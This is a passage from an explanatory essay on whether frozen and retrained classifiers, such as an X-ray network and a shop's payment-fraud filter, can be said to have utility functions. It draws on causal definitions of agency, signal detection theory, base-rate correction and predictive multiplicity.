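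The results also matter to people who choose loss functions. A hospital might regard a missed case of pneumonia as 99 times worse than a false alarm, and its engineers might use that ratio in the loss function. According to Caplin and colleagues, the hospital may get more useful information from nearly equal weights, and can apply its own values when it acts on the scores. The weight in a loss function is then poor evidence of what the hospital wants. An engineer might give missed cases a weight of 0.7 because the model trains better that way, even if nobody thinks a missed case is only 2⅓ times as bad as a false alarm.

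### People and language models

Humans show a similar pattern in several tasks. Caplin and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which people earned more for correct answers in some rounds than in others. The first two results columns below show whether the estimates met the condition, and the last shows a statistical test.

| Task | NIAS | NIAC | Stricter condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling 49 red balls from 51 | Met | Met | Rejected |
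| Counting the balls in a display | Met | Met | Rejected |
| Finding the most frequent shape | Met | Not met | Rejected |
| Counting correct equations | Met | Met | Not rejected |
| Judging the size of an angle | Met | Not met | Not rejected |
| Detecting pneumonia (network) | Met | Met | Rejected |

The researchers suggest that some tasks do not respond to extra effort. People may reach their limit in judging an angle even when little is at stake, and a larger reward then makes no difference. (The estimates for angles break NIAC, but by no more than chance could explain.)

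The X-ray network's results match those of people judging balls, but this doesn't show that the causes are alike, because the two conditions concern only the pattern of results. People presumably looked harder when the reward was higher, whereas the training program followed rules that engineers had written.

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, extended the approach to a language model that sorted texts into six levels of hate speech. They estimated its utility function from 200 pairs, each made up of a text's true level and the model's answer. In the estimated function, correct answers had higher utilities than most mistakes, and recognising the most toxic texts had the highest utility.

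They acknowledge that trivial utilities can satisfy both conditions, so they choose the function that satisfies them by the widest margin, but they say nothing guarantees that it is close to the true one. The data are also sparse, since 200 pairs spread over 36 combinations of level and answer average fewer than six per combination. The high utility for the most toxic texts could mean that the model gives them priority, or simply that they are the easiest to recognise.

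### The training process as the chooser

The X-ray experiment needed a new set of networks for each loss function because changing the loss has no effect on a network that is already trained. Caplin and colleagues therefore say they are studying the choices of the training procedure. In their model, the options are different ways of learning about X-rays, and each trained network reflects one choice among them, as a basket of groceries reflects one choice by a shopper.

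An observer can therefore apply only part of the test to a single frozen network. NIAS applies, because the observer can check whether replacing one score with another would reduce a given loss. NIAC compares learning under different incentives, so it requires more than one network. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy make the same point about their own method, in which any cost of learning will fit a single network.

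A behaviourist could take these results as evidence that the training process has a utility function, made up of the loss and the pseudo-costs. A mentalist would find only the loss in the training code, where its formula helps cause every adjustment to the weights. The pseudo-costs are not written anywhere, and they summarise the combined effect of stopping rules, step sizes and other settings. Defenders of the makers' view could add that engineers chose the loss and all of these settings.

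To repeat the experiment with payments, the shop would have to train new filters with fraud weighted at, say, 4, 9 and 99 times a lost sale, and compare what each had learned. The filter already in use would only be one of the results compared.

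## Whether the rule would change if its effects changed

The X-ray experiment varied what the networks were trained to achieve. An experimenter can also keep the goal fixed and change the effects of the decisions. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, if the "accept" button on a shop's till started to cancel orders, the staff would stop pressing it, because they press it to make sales. A payment filter might go on accepting and declining payments as before.

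The definition separates systems that act for a reason from systems that happen to do the right thing. A firm sets its price to make a profit, so it would change the price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

### The mouse on the ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left one. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

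0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. If the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, the chances for left and right swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. It should also go left if that probability stays at 0.9 but the ice gets so bad that the mouse ends up where it meant to go only a quarter of the time. If both change, right is the better choice again.

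Kenton and colleagues draw this as a diagram of three variables: the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. They give each variable a partner, called its mechanism, that fixes how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism is the mouse's decision rule for the choice, the 0.75 for the position and the 0.9 for getting the cheese. They draw an arrow from another mechanism to the decision rule if changing that mechanism alone changes the rule. These arrows are the evidence that the mouse is an agent.

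The timing of the experimenter's change matters. If the cheese moves on every trial and the mouse has time to learn, the change comes before the mouse has settled on a policy, so the policy can adapt. If the mouse has already settled on a policy and the cheese moves on only one trial, the mouse will go right and find nothing. This failure doesn't count against the mouse, because a mouse that learns only from earlier trials could not have done better.

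Two more checks show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants cheese will stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means of getting cheese. If the floor carries the mouse left or right regardless of its choice, the mouse has no reason to respond to the location of the cheese either. A system that kept changing its output in that situation would be doing so for some reason other than the output's effects.

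### Thermostats and their makers

A thermostat fails this test because its rule stays the same when its effects change. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines wiring one to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat switches the air conditioner on, which makes the room colder. Kenton and colleagues use a similar example and conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent. But they count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, because designers who had known about the change would probably have built a different thermostat.

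"Discovering Agents" counts the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. It generally doesn't count the learned policy as one, because the policy no longer changes once training is over.

Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But by this standard, almost any tool counts as an agent when combined with the people who made or chose it. A plumber who picks a rock to block a pipe would have picked a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together are an agent. The same is true of the fairground's height bar and the people who put it up. In these cases only the people adapt, so calling the combination an agent is hard to distinguish from saying that the goals are the makers'. The label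 is more informative when an automatic process does the adapting, as in a training run that nobody supervises.

When Kenton and colleagues presented the work on an online forum, one reader objected that most people think of agents as physical systems, and that a device combined with the process that created it is a strange object. Another asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the researchers replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. The researcher contrasted both with "proper agents", such as people, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. This narrower idea of agency is the more interesting one to test on a payment filter.

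### Crossing the wires

Suppose a faulty update to a shop's payment system swaps the effects of the filter's outputs, so "decline" lets a payment through and "accept" blocks it. As in an earlier example, 90 of every 100 payments have a 5% chance of fraud and the other 10 have a 50% chance; each good sale earns the shop 1, and each fraud that gets through costs it 4. The table shows the average profit on 100 payments for three thresholds.

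| Threshold | Payments marked "accept" | Profit, normal wiring | Profit, crossed wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 52.5 |
| 0.2 | The safer 90 | 67.5 | −15 |
| 1 | All | 52.5 | 0 |

Of the three thresholds, 0.2 is the best with normal wiring and the worst with crossed wiring, which makes the shop turn away safe customers and serve risky ones.

A frozen filter stays at 0.2 and loses 15 on every 100 payments until somebody notices. The staff who then repair it are responding to the loss, which the filter never does, so the only utility function involved is theirs. Levine says the old objection that goals belong only to a program's operator is right for calculators and compilers. On this test, it is also right for the frozen filter.

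Suppose the shop retrains its filter every night on fraud labels, and eventually learns whether each payment was fraudulent, including those it blocked. What the shop does with a payment doesn't affect whether a thief sent it, so crossing the wires changes neither the labels nor the training loss. Each night's training produces the same scores as before, the threshold stays at 0.2, and the shop goes on losing 15. If thieves start to use familiar devices, the filter's weights will soon shift because different payments are now fraudulent, but its training still doesn't take into account the effects of its decisions.

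The nightly training does pass a different swap test. If an engineer reversed the loss function so that it rewarded high scores for honest payments and low scores for frauds, the next night's training would reverse the scores. We can therefore treat the training process as an agent whose decisions are the scores and whose utility is the negative of the loss. That utility measures predictive accuracy and doesn't include the shop's profit.

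The retrained filter is harder to judge if it learns only from the previous day's payments that went through. The payments that go through on the first day after the fault all come from the risky group, and half are fraudulent. A simple model trained only on these might give every payment a score of 0.5. The filter then marks everything "decline", everything goes through, and the shop makes 52.5. That night the model is retrained on both groups and returns to its old scores, and the next day the shop loses 15.

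The check with the moving floor shows that the filter had not adapted, though an observer who looked only at the good day might think it had. If the staff ignored the filter and decided for themselves which payments to let through, the filter's decisions would no longer have any effects, but the staff's choices would still change the training data and therefore the scores.

Training data can also make a system adapt when its designers meant to prevent this. Some researchers worry that recommender systems push people towards extreme views because people with such views click more predictably. One proposal was to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers commonly build such models from past clicks. If users started to react differently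 to recommendations, the data would change, which would change the predicted clicks and then the recommender's policy. The filter that analysts trained on each customer's profit over the following year has a similar loop, because the profit depends partly on how customers react to the filter's decisions.

### A filter tuned on profit

Suppose instead that a program sets the threshold. Every day it tries all three thresholds on small random samples of payments, and for all other payments it uses the threshold that made the most money the day before. The day after the fault, it moves the threshold to 0. The filter then marks every payment "decline", and profit rises from −15 to 52.5. Profit can't return to 67.5, because with crossed wires the filter would have to mark only the risky payments "accept", and no threshold does that if the filter always gives "accept" to low scores. A program that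 could also reverse the direction of the rule would restore the full 67.5.

This tuner is a simple bandit algorithm, and Kenton and colleagues show how their method applies to one. What it learns in one round affects its choice in the next, so a lasting change in the rewards changes its policy. Their procedure therefore labels the choice a decision and the reward a utility. Butlin would disagree, because the tuner's choices today don't affect which payments arrive tomorrow.

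In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe adaptation as a matter of degree. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. They suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts, and how many kinds of environmental change and how many changes of goal it can handle. The tuner takes a day to adapt and recovers most of the profit, so an experimenter who checked after an hour would have missed the adaptation.

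The utility the tuner maximizes is the figure it receives, which may not be what the owner wants. Suppose the wiring is normal, but fraud losses take two months to reach the accounts, and the daily figure counts every completed payment as 1. Accepting everything then records 100, compared with 90 at a threshold of 0.2, so the tuner accepts everything. The shop actually makes 52.5 instead of 67.5. Its owner chose the daily figure but does not value sales to thieves, so the tuner's behaviour does not express the owner's preferences. If the shop switches the tuner off, the filter's threshold stays fixed and will not respond to the next fault.

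### A built-in reversal

An engineer could easily make the frozen filter pass the swap test by adding an input that indicates whether the wires are crossed and an instruction to reverse every decision if they are. This filter would immediately keep all 67.5 of the profit, which is better than the tuner does.

Whether the filter has adapted depends on how we describe it. Abel and colleagues note that we can call a policy adaptive because its output changes with its input, or fixed because it always gives the same output for the same input. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, if the report about the wires is one of the filter's observations, its decision rule has stayed the same. If an observer leaves that report out of the diagram, the rule linking payments to decisions has changed, and the filter looks like an agent.

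The two systems would behave differently after a change that the engineer didn't foresee. Suppose the wiring is normal, but the bank takes over liability for all fraud, so a fraud that gets through costs the shop nothing. Accepting every payment is now worth 90.5, compared with 85.5 at the old threshold. The tuner will move its threshold to accept every payment, but the filter with the reversal instruction will stay at 0.2. The expected-cost program has the opposite weakness. It handles the change in liability, because it has an input for who bears the loss, but it fails when the wires are crossed.

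### Finding out about the change

A shopkeeper who doesn't know that the wires are crossed will keep declining risky payments, and nobody would conclude that she doesn't care about money. The test of Kenton and colleagues therefore requires that the system can become aware of the change. People can hear about it, and the mouse can learn from repeated trials. It is less clear what would count as informing a frozen filter. Unlike the shopkeeper, the filter couldn't use the information, because it has no input that could carry it, and an engineer who adds such an input has built a different filter.

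A reader in the forum discussion raised a more general difficulty. Running the test on a physical system requires deciding which part of the system is the policy and whether anything inside it represents the effects of its actions. The reader doubted that these questions have objective answers. The researcher agreed that the method relies on such a division, but said that repeated interactions provide a natural one. The mouse's position on one trial is an ordinary variable, while the slipperiness that stays the same over many trials is a mechanism.

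An agent that isn't told about the change has to infer it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that when agents observe only their own history, any information they have about their environment must be in their memory. The profit tuner has a small memory that holds the previous day's profit at each threshold. The frozen filter stores nothing about the results of its decisions.

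### Where the system ends

The verdict also depends on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which a factory then builds. If the diagram includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct, their procedure labels the blueprint a decision and correct readings the utility. If the observer leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the observer keeps the blueprint but leaves out whether the readings are correct, the thermometer becomes the utility.

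The same thing can happen with the frozen filter. Suppose staff edit the acceptance rule after the wires cross, and profit recovers. In a diagram of only the rule and the profit, the filter appears to adapt. Adding the staff shows that they, not the filter, are adapting. The number of agents can also depend on the diagram. Some reinforcement learning systems contain an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates how good they are. Kenton and colleagues find two agents when they model these separately and one when they use a coarser diagram.

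Even if agency is relative to such choices, as Abel and colleagues argue, some choices are more useful than others. A merchant who wants to know what will happen over a holiday weekend can swap the effects of each filter's decisions on a test system, keep the staff away from it, and see which filters still adapt. The tuned filter would adapt, but the frozen and retrained filters would not.

### What robust adaptation requires

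An engineer could keep adding instructions to the frozen filter, one for each possible change. A theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) concerns what such a list would have to contain. The theorem applies to an agent that learns of each change in its environment and responds with a policy. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. The changes are "local interventions", which set a variable to a fixed value or otherwise transform it without reference to other variables, and random mixtures of these. If the agent's regret is small for all of them, its policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. The error in the model shrinks with the regret, and for almost all decision problems of the type studied, the policies of an agent with zero regret determine the model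 exactly.

*Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that an agent can keep its utility high through all these disturbances only if it accounts for how the immediate causes of its utility work, how the causes of those causes work, and so on back through the environment.

The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a perfect agent values a good sale at 1 and a fraud at −4, so it accepts payments with less than a 0.2 chance of fraud. An experimenter takes a group of payments with an unknown fraud rate a, replaces a random share β of them with known frauds, and tells the agent the share. The agent stops accepting them when

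a + (1 − a)β = 0.2

If this happens when β is 0.158, then a is 0.05. Next, the experimenter looks for the effect of a criminal gang. The fraud rate is 0.05 when the gang is inactive and an unknown b when it is active. The experimenter makes the gang active with probability α and tells the agent this probability. If the agent stops accepting when α is 1/3, then

(2/3) × 0.05 + (1/3) × b = 0.2

and b is 0.5. The experimenter has learned how much the gang increases fraud by watching an agent that does nothing except accept and decline.

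This works only if the experimenter knows the agent's utility, because decisions alone can't separate beliefs from utility. Levine stresses that the theorem doesn't establish how the agent represents the model, or whether it does at all. A long list of instructions covering every local intervention would contain the information in a causal model of payment fraud, even if no engineer had meant to put one there. A behaviourist could be satisfied with that, but a mentalist would want to know whether anything in the program works as a model.

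The frozen filter does not respond to interventions, so the theorem implies nothing about what it has learned. The retrained filter faces a further obstacle, because a table of features and labels generally does not show which causes which. Theft may cause a mismatch of countries, for example, but the mismatch does not cause theft. Richens and Everitt point out that a system trained only on such a table cannot in general learn the causal structure it would need to handle every shift.

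Their theorem does not cover the crossed wires, because it excludes changes to the agent's decision and assumes that the decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment on which the utility depends. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment. Such an agent is closer to a filter whose output determines whether a payment goes through.

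A related theorem varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can carry out many different goals of up to n steps, and prove that an observer can work out from such an agent's choices how the environment responds to its actions. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, and the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

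√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an agent is perfect at goals of up to 51 steps, and a result has a probability of 0.5, an estimate of that probability from the agent's choices can be off by at most 0.1. But an agent can provably be perfect at goals that concern only the next step while its choices put no useful limit on these probabilities. A filter that judges each payment by its immediate result could therefore do its job perfectly without having learned a model of these probabilities.

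In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) use the causal definition to classify AI systems, setting three conditions for what they call functional agency. A system must generate actions that serve some objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. They treat each condition as a matter of degree and exclude thermostats, which react to the temperature but have no model of outcomes and do not adapt. These conditions would also exclude the frozen filter. The profit tuner does adapt, and its record of what each threshold earned is a very simple model of outcomes.

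## Whether the attributed utility survives a changed environment

Crossing the wires changes what a filter's decisions do. More often, the decisions keep their effects but the customers change, as when a shop expands to a country with more fraud. The stability test is whether the filter's utility function, not its behaviour, stays the same after such a move. When fraud becomes more common, a chooser with fixed utilities has to change its rule, which a frozen filter cannot do.

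### One cutoff, several base rates

Suppose that 2% of payments are fraudulent, an accepted fraud costs four times as much as a lost sale, and the filter's scores are accurate. Before the filter uses a payment's features, the odds of fraud are 1 to 49. The threshold of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, so the features must multiply the starting odds by 49/4, or 12.25, to reach it. This multiplier, called a likelihood ratio, is how many times more common those features are among frauds than among good payments.

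Now suppose that fraud rises to 10% of payments, but frauds and good payments each look the same as before. The starting odds of fraud are 1 to 9, so a payment with a likelihood ratio of 12.25 has odds of 12.25 to 9, or a 58% chance of fraud. Its features haven't changed, so the filter still scores it 0.2. The filter now accepts payments with up to a 58% chance of fraud. An observer who inferred the cost ratio from actual fraud rates would now get 0.73 instead of 4, although nothing inside the filter has changed.

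A maximiser with the old costs would still decline at a 20% chance of fraud. If the prior odds of fraud are 1 to 9, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 is enough to reach 20%, and the old filter would score that evidence at about 0.04. The same calculation works for other base rates.

| Share of payments that are fraudulent | Chance of fraud at the frozen cutoff | Implied cost ratio | Cutoff for a maximiser with a ratio of 4 |
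|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6% | 16.2 | 49.75 |
| 2% | 20% | 4 | 12.25 |
| 7.5% | 50% | 1 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 58% | 0.73 | 2.25 |

The frozen filter is the best rule for some cost ratio in every row, so it would pass the expected-utility test in each country separately. It fails the test on the combined logs because it declines payments with a 25% chance of fraud in one country and accepts payments with a 50% chance in another.

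### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists study the same problem with signal detection theory, a model of how people and animals make decisions from uncertain evidence. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, explain its central distinction. Sensitivity is how well an observer can tell two states of the world apart, and the criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting one of them. To earn the most reward, the observer should set the criterion at a likelihood ratio that, for payments, is

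β = [P(good) / P(fraud)] × (a/b)

where a is the cost of a lost sale and b the cost of an accepted fraud. This gives 49 × 1/4 in the old country and 9 × 1/4 in the new one.

*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of someone who looks out of the window each morning and drives to work if it looks like rain, or cycles if it doesn't. When the rainy season starts, this person should begin to drive on mornings that look only slightly threatening, even if they dislike getting wet exactly as much as before.

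We can calculate the cost of a frozen criterion if we assume a level of sensitivity. Suppose the evidence for good and fraudulent payments follows two bell curves of equal width, with centres two standard deviations apart. The table shows the results for 1,000 payments, where a lost sale costs 1 and an accepted fraud costs 4.

| Base rate and cutoff | Frauds accepted | Good payments declined | Total cost |
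|---|---|---|---|
| 2% fraud, cutoff 12.25 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 10% fraud, cutoff 12.25 | 60 | 11 | 251 |
| 10% fraud, cutoff 2.25 | 28 | 72 | 182 |

An observer who had inferred a cost ratio of 4 in the old country would expect the filter to decline 144 of every 1,000 payments in the new one, but it declines 51. Using the cutoff alone, the observer would predict every decision correctly.

*Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* makes a similar comparison with animals. It calculates the best criterion for each experimental condition and uses it as a benchmark for the animals' performance. Unlike the frozen filter, whose criterion stays fixed, an animal can move its criterion in the right direction even if it falls short of the benchmark.

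This matters for the view that attributing a utility function is justified only if it helps predict behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of goal-directedness covers only the environment in which the observer takes it, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they lead to different situations. They suggest that a true goal might be one that still predicts behaviour after the environment changes, while a spurious goal fits only one environment. By that standard, a cost ratio of 4 is a spurious goal for the frozen filter, unless the observer adds to it.

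### Correcting the scores

The standard correction for a changed base rate doesn't require retraining. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker multiply the score for each class by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescale the results so they add up to 1. For a payment with a fraud score of 0.2, the fraud term becomes 0.2 × 0.10/0.02 = 1, and the non-fraud term becomes 0.8 × 0.90/0.98 = 0.73. The corrected fraud score is 1/1.73, or 0.58.

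A shop may not know the new base rate, because it takes time to find out which payments were fraudulent. Saerens and colleagues describe an older method that uses only the classifier's own decisions. In the bell-curve example, the filter declines 40% of frauds and 1.2% of good payments. When it moves to the new country, the share of payments it declines rises from 2% to 5.1%. If π is the new base rate, then

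0.40π + 0.012(1 − π) = 0.051

and π is about 0.10. Their own method uses the scores instead. It corrects every score using a guess at the base rate, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guesses settle.

They tested both methods on artificial data, with a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up 10% of the new cases, their method estimated its share at 14.7%, and the older method at 18.1%. Correcting the outputs with their estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they got by supplying the true share. A statistical test for a changed base rate detected every real change in all ten runs and gave no false alarms.

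Elkan proves an equivalent formula and calls it remarkable that a classifier trained on one population can be used on another. But these corrections assume that each class looks the same as before, which may not hold for payments. During the summer holidays, for example, many honest customers order from unfamiliar devices abroad. The filter would decline more payments, the calculation would give a higher fraud rate, and the corrected scores would make the filter decline even more travellers' payments.

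When the assumption holds, a filter that corrects its own scores can adapt to the changed environment, which the frozen filter couldn't do. Its threshold stays at 0.2 and its implied cost ratio at 4, while the evidence it requires falls from 12.25 to 2.25. Its behaviour changes because it applies the same utility to corrected scores.

### The reply that the belief is out of date

Someone who thinks the frozen filter has a utility function can reply that the filter still considers a fraud four times as bad as a lost sale, but wrongly believes that only 2% of payments are fraudulent. We would say the same about a shop assistant who moved to the new country without learning that fraud is more common there. Similarly, Sam still liked avocado after eating the spoonful of wasabi.

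The code of some filters supports this reply. Elkan points out that a Bayesian classifier in effect learns a separate model of each class, so changing the class proportions in its training data changes only its estimate of the base rate. An engineer could find the 2% base rate in such a filter and change it to 10%. Other models spread the base rate across many weights, so no single number represents it.

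The reply is hard to test without the code, because decisions alone can't separate beliefs from costs. A belief in 2% fraud with a cost ratio of 4 leads to the same decisions as a belief in 7.5% fraud with a ratio of 1. Experiments on people have a similar problem. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) analyses experiments in which people chose between two cages, and notes that the size of the reward and the amount of random error affect those choices only through their ratio. In other experiments, subjects reported their probabilities directly. The filter's score is the closest equivalent to such a report, and it is still 0.2 for a payment with a 58% chance of fraud.

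A different kind of decision could also separate belief from preference. Suppose the shop's program can insure an accepted payment against fraud for 40% of what a fraud would cost. The insurance is worth buying if the chance of fraud is above 40%, however bad a lost sale is. A chooser who believed that borderline payments had a 20% chance of fraud would refuse it, while one who knew the chance was 58% but minded fraud less than before would buy it. If the program used the filter's scores to decide, it would refuse, which would support the reply over the claim that the filter's preferences had changed. But the ordinary filter makes only one kind of decision, so its supposed belief never affects any other kind.

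Economists who lack a second decision must instead assume something about preferences. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) studies New York City judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial partly by predicting whether they will fail to appear in court. Rambachan proves that if every characteristic of a defendant might affect a judge's preferences, any pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate beliefs. Testing whether a judge's beliefs are accurate therefore requires assuming that some characteristics, such as a history of missed court dates, can affect only those beliefs. It also requires limits on how often the detained defendants would have failed to appear, which Rambachan gets from the nearly random assignment of cases to judges.

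A judge then fails the test if the people they released turn out to be riskier than comparable people they detained could have been. At least 20% of the judges failed. They reacted too little to the difference between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants.

It is natural to assume that moving the filter to another country doesn't change how bad a fraud is. On that assumption, the filter fails in the same way as those judges, but more severely, because it doesn't react to the base rate at all. It therefore can't be a maximiser with accurate beliefs and stable costs. We still can't tell whether it is a maximiser with a false belief or a program that compares a score with a threshold, because both make the same decisions in every country.

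As with the crossed wires, the filter can't respond to news of the change, because it has no input for such news. On the view Helton (2020) defends in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, this inability would mean that the filter never had the belief. She argues that anyone with strong evidence against a belief is rationally obliged to revise it, and that nobody can be obliged to do what they are unable to do. A state that its owner can't revise with their existing psychological mechanisms must therefore be something other than a belief, such as a supposition or a pretence.

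"Supposition" describes the 2% rather well, since the filter uses a figure taken from its training data. A defender could object that Helton writes about subjects with rational obligations, and that a filter needs beliefs only in the thin sense that McCarthy's thermostat has them. But even the thermostat's "belief" that the room is too cold ends when the room warms up, while the filter's assumed base rate stays the same when the actual amount of fraud changes.

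On the predictive view, the outdated belief adds little, because "a ratio of 4 and a fixed belief in 2% fraud" predicts the same decisions as "decline at a likelihood ratio of 12.25", which needs only one number. The longer description is useful to someone about to repair the filter, because it distinguishes correcting the base rate from changing the owner's costs.

### What retraining changes

Nightly retraining on fresh fraud labels also lets the filter adjust to a higher base rate, even though the filter retrained this way failed the swap test. Once 10% of its labels are fraud, its scores rise, and with the same threshold of 0.2 it stops payments with a likelihood ratio above 2.25. Its cost ratio seems to stay at 4 over many versions.

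However, retraining can also change decisions for reasons unrelated to fraud. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 paper by Leo Breiman and connects it with recent work on underspecification, the problem that training data and a training method may not determine a single model. When equally accurate models disagree about particular cases, researchers call it predictive multiplicity. For example, one model may reject a loan applicant whom an equally accurate model would accept (*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, 2026). *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that some patients' results depend on the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts a training run.

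Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 similarly accurate models to predict which people released from Catalan prisons would return. Two models picked at random made the same prediction for 91% of people, and all 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70%. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the cutoff. The models' weights differed considerably, so an observer who inferred priorities from the weights would have attributed quite different priorities to models that mostly made the same predictions.

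This was much better than the worst case. For 78 models that each misclassify 35% of people, roughly the error rate of the study's basic models, Singh and Castillo's formula guarantees only 54% agreement. They note that earlier studies often found more disagreement, and suggest that theirs found less partly because they required the models to meet extra conditions, such as never lowering a person's score because of a sign of higher risk.

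A high agreement rate is also less reassuring when one decision is rare. In the old country, the bell-curve filter declines 20 of every 1,000 payments, 8 of them fraudulent. A new version could instead decline 8 other frauds and 12 other good payments. The two versions would decline none of the same payments, yet they would be equally accurate and agree on 96% of payments.

Updates to larger systems can have similar effects. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared versions of language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. A minor update reliably changed the results on 21% of test questions, and a new generation changed them on 28%. Losses on some questions partly cancelled gains on others.

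*Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) compared two ways of predicting which decisions will change. On every chemistry dataset it tested, disagreement between the current model and a second model trained on a resampled version of the data was a better guide than the current model's uncertainty. *zScore-N* (2026), which describes a network that scores the reputation of blockchain wallets, reports that versions trained from different random starting points agree to within a sixth of a point, and concludes that routine retraining gives an equivalent model. But random starting points are only one source of variation, and a payment filter's nightly retraining also brings in new data.

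### Whether successive versions share a utility function

Two versions of a fraud filter can classify the same payment differently even if the utility functions attributed to them give fraud the same negative value. Suppose version 1 checks only whether the device is unfamiliar, version 2 checks only whether the countries match, and 20 out of 1,000 payments are fraudulent.

| Warning signs | Payments | Frauds |
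|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar device only | 30 | 4 |
| Mismatched countries only | 30 | 4 |
| Both | 10 | 6 |
| Neither | 930 | 6 |

Version 1 gives a score of 0.25 to the 40 payments from unfamiliar devices, 10 of which are fraudulent. Version 2 gives 0.25 to the 40 payments with mismatched countries, 10 of which are also fraudulent. Both give everything else about 0.01, which is also accurate. With a threshold of 0.2, each version declines 40 payments and costs the shop 70. They make different decisions on 60 payments because they use different information, although the same utility function can be attributed to both.

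We can therefore say that the versions share a utility function over sales and frauds, but not one over accepting and declining particular payments, which is how the simplest behaviourist construction defines utility. Replacing version 1 with version 2 reverses some decisions on identical payments, so a behaviourist would have to treat the versions either as one inconsistent chooser or as separate choosers. A mentalist who regarded the stored threshold as a preference would conclude that the preference had survived, even though everything that gave the scores their meaning had been replaced.

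Real versions share a cost ratio of 4 if about a fifth of each version's borderline payments are fraudulent, even if different payments are borderline for each version. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that how someone weighs two kinds of error is easier to infer from more uncertain decisions. Borderline payments, on which versions are most likely to disagree, are therefore also the best evidence of the cost ratio they share.

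Combining the versions can make the shared ratio disappear. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of their models assigns. Compared with their basic models, this policy wrongly flagged fewer of the people who did not return to prison (28% instead of 43%), but missed more of those who did (31% instead of 17%). An observer would infer a greater concern about false alarms, although nobody had changed any model's cutoff. In this case the concern can be traced to Singh and Castillo, who defend the policy with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant.

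## When a language model makes the decision

A shop could also give the decision to a language model. In the prompt, the shop would list the warning signs of fraud, describe one payment, and ask for a single word, "accept" or "decline". The model's weights stay the same from one payment to the next. If the instructions also stay the same and the shop switches off random variation in the answers, the model and instructions together form a frozen rule.

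For each possible next token, the model computes a number called a logit, and a setting called temperature controls how consistently it picks the token with the highest logit. Suppose the logit for "accept" is 2 higher than the logit for "decline". At a temperature of 1, the odds of accepting are e², or about 7 to 1. At 0.5 they are about 55 to 1, and at zero the model always accepts. The gap between the logits therefore functions like the filter's score. Engineers can also keep the threshold outside the model, as in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), where a frozen scorer rates each message and a separate rule blocks those that score too high.

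In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove that this way of picking tokens is equivalent to a standard economic model of choice in which each option has a fixed utility, here its logit, plus a random disturbance. The proof works for any logits, including those of a model that answers nonsensically, so they still had to test whether the choices were consistent.

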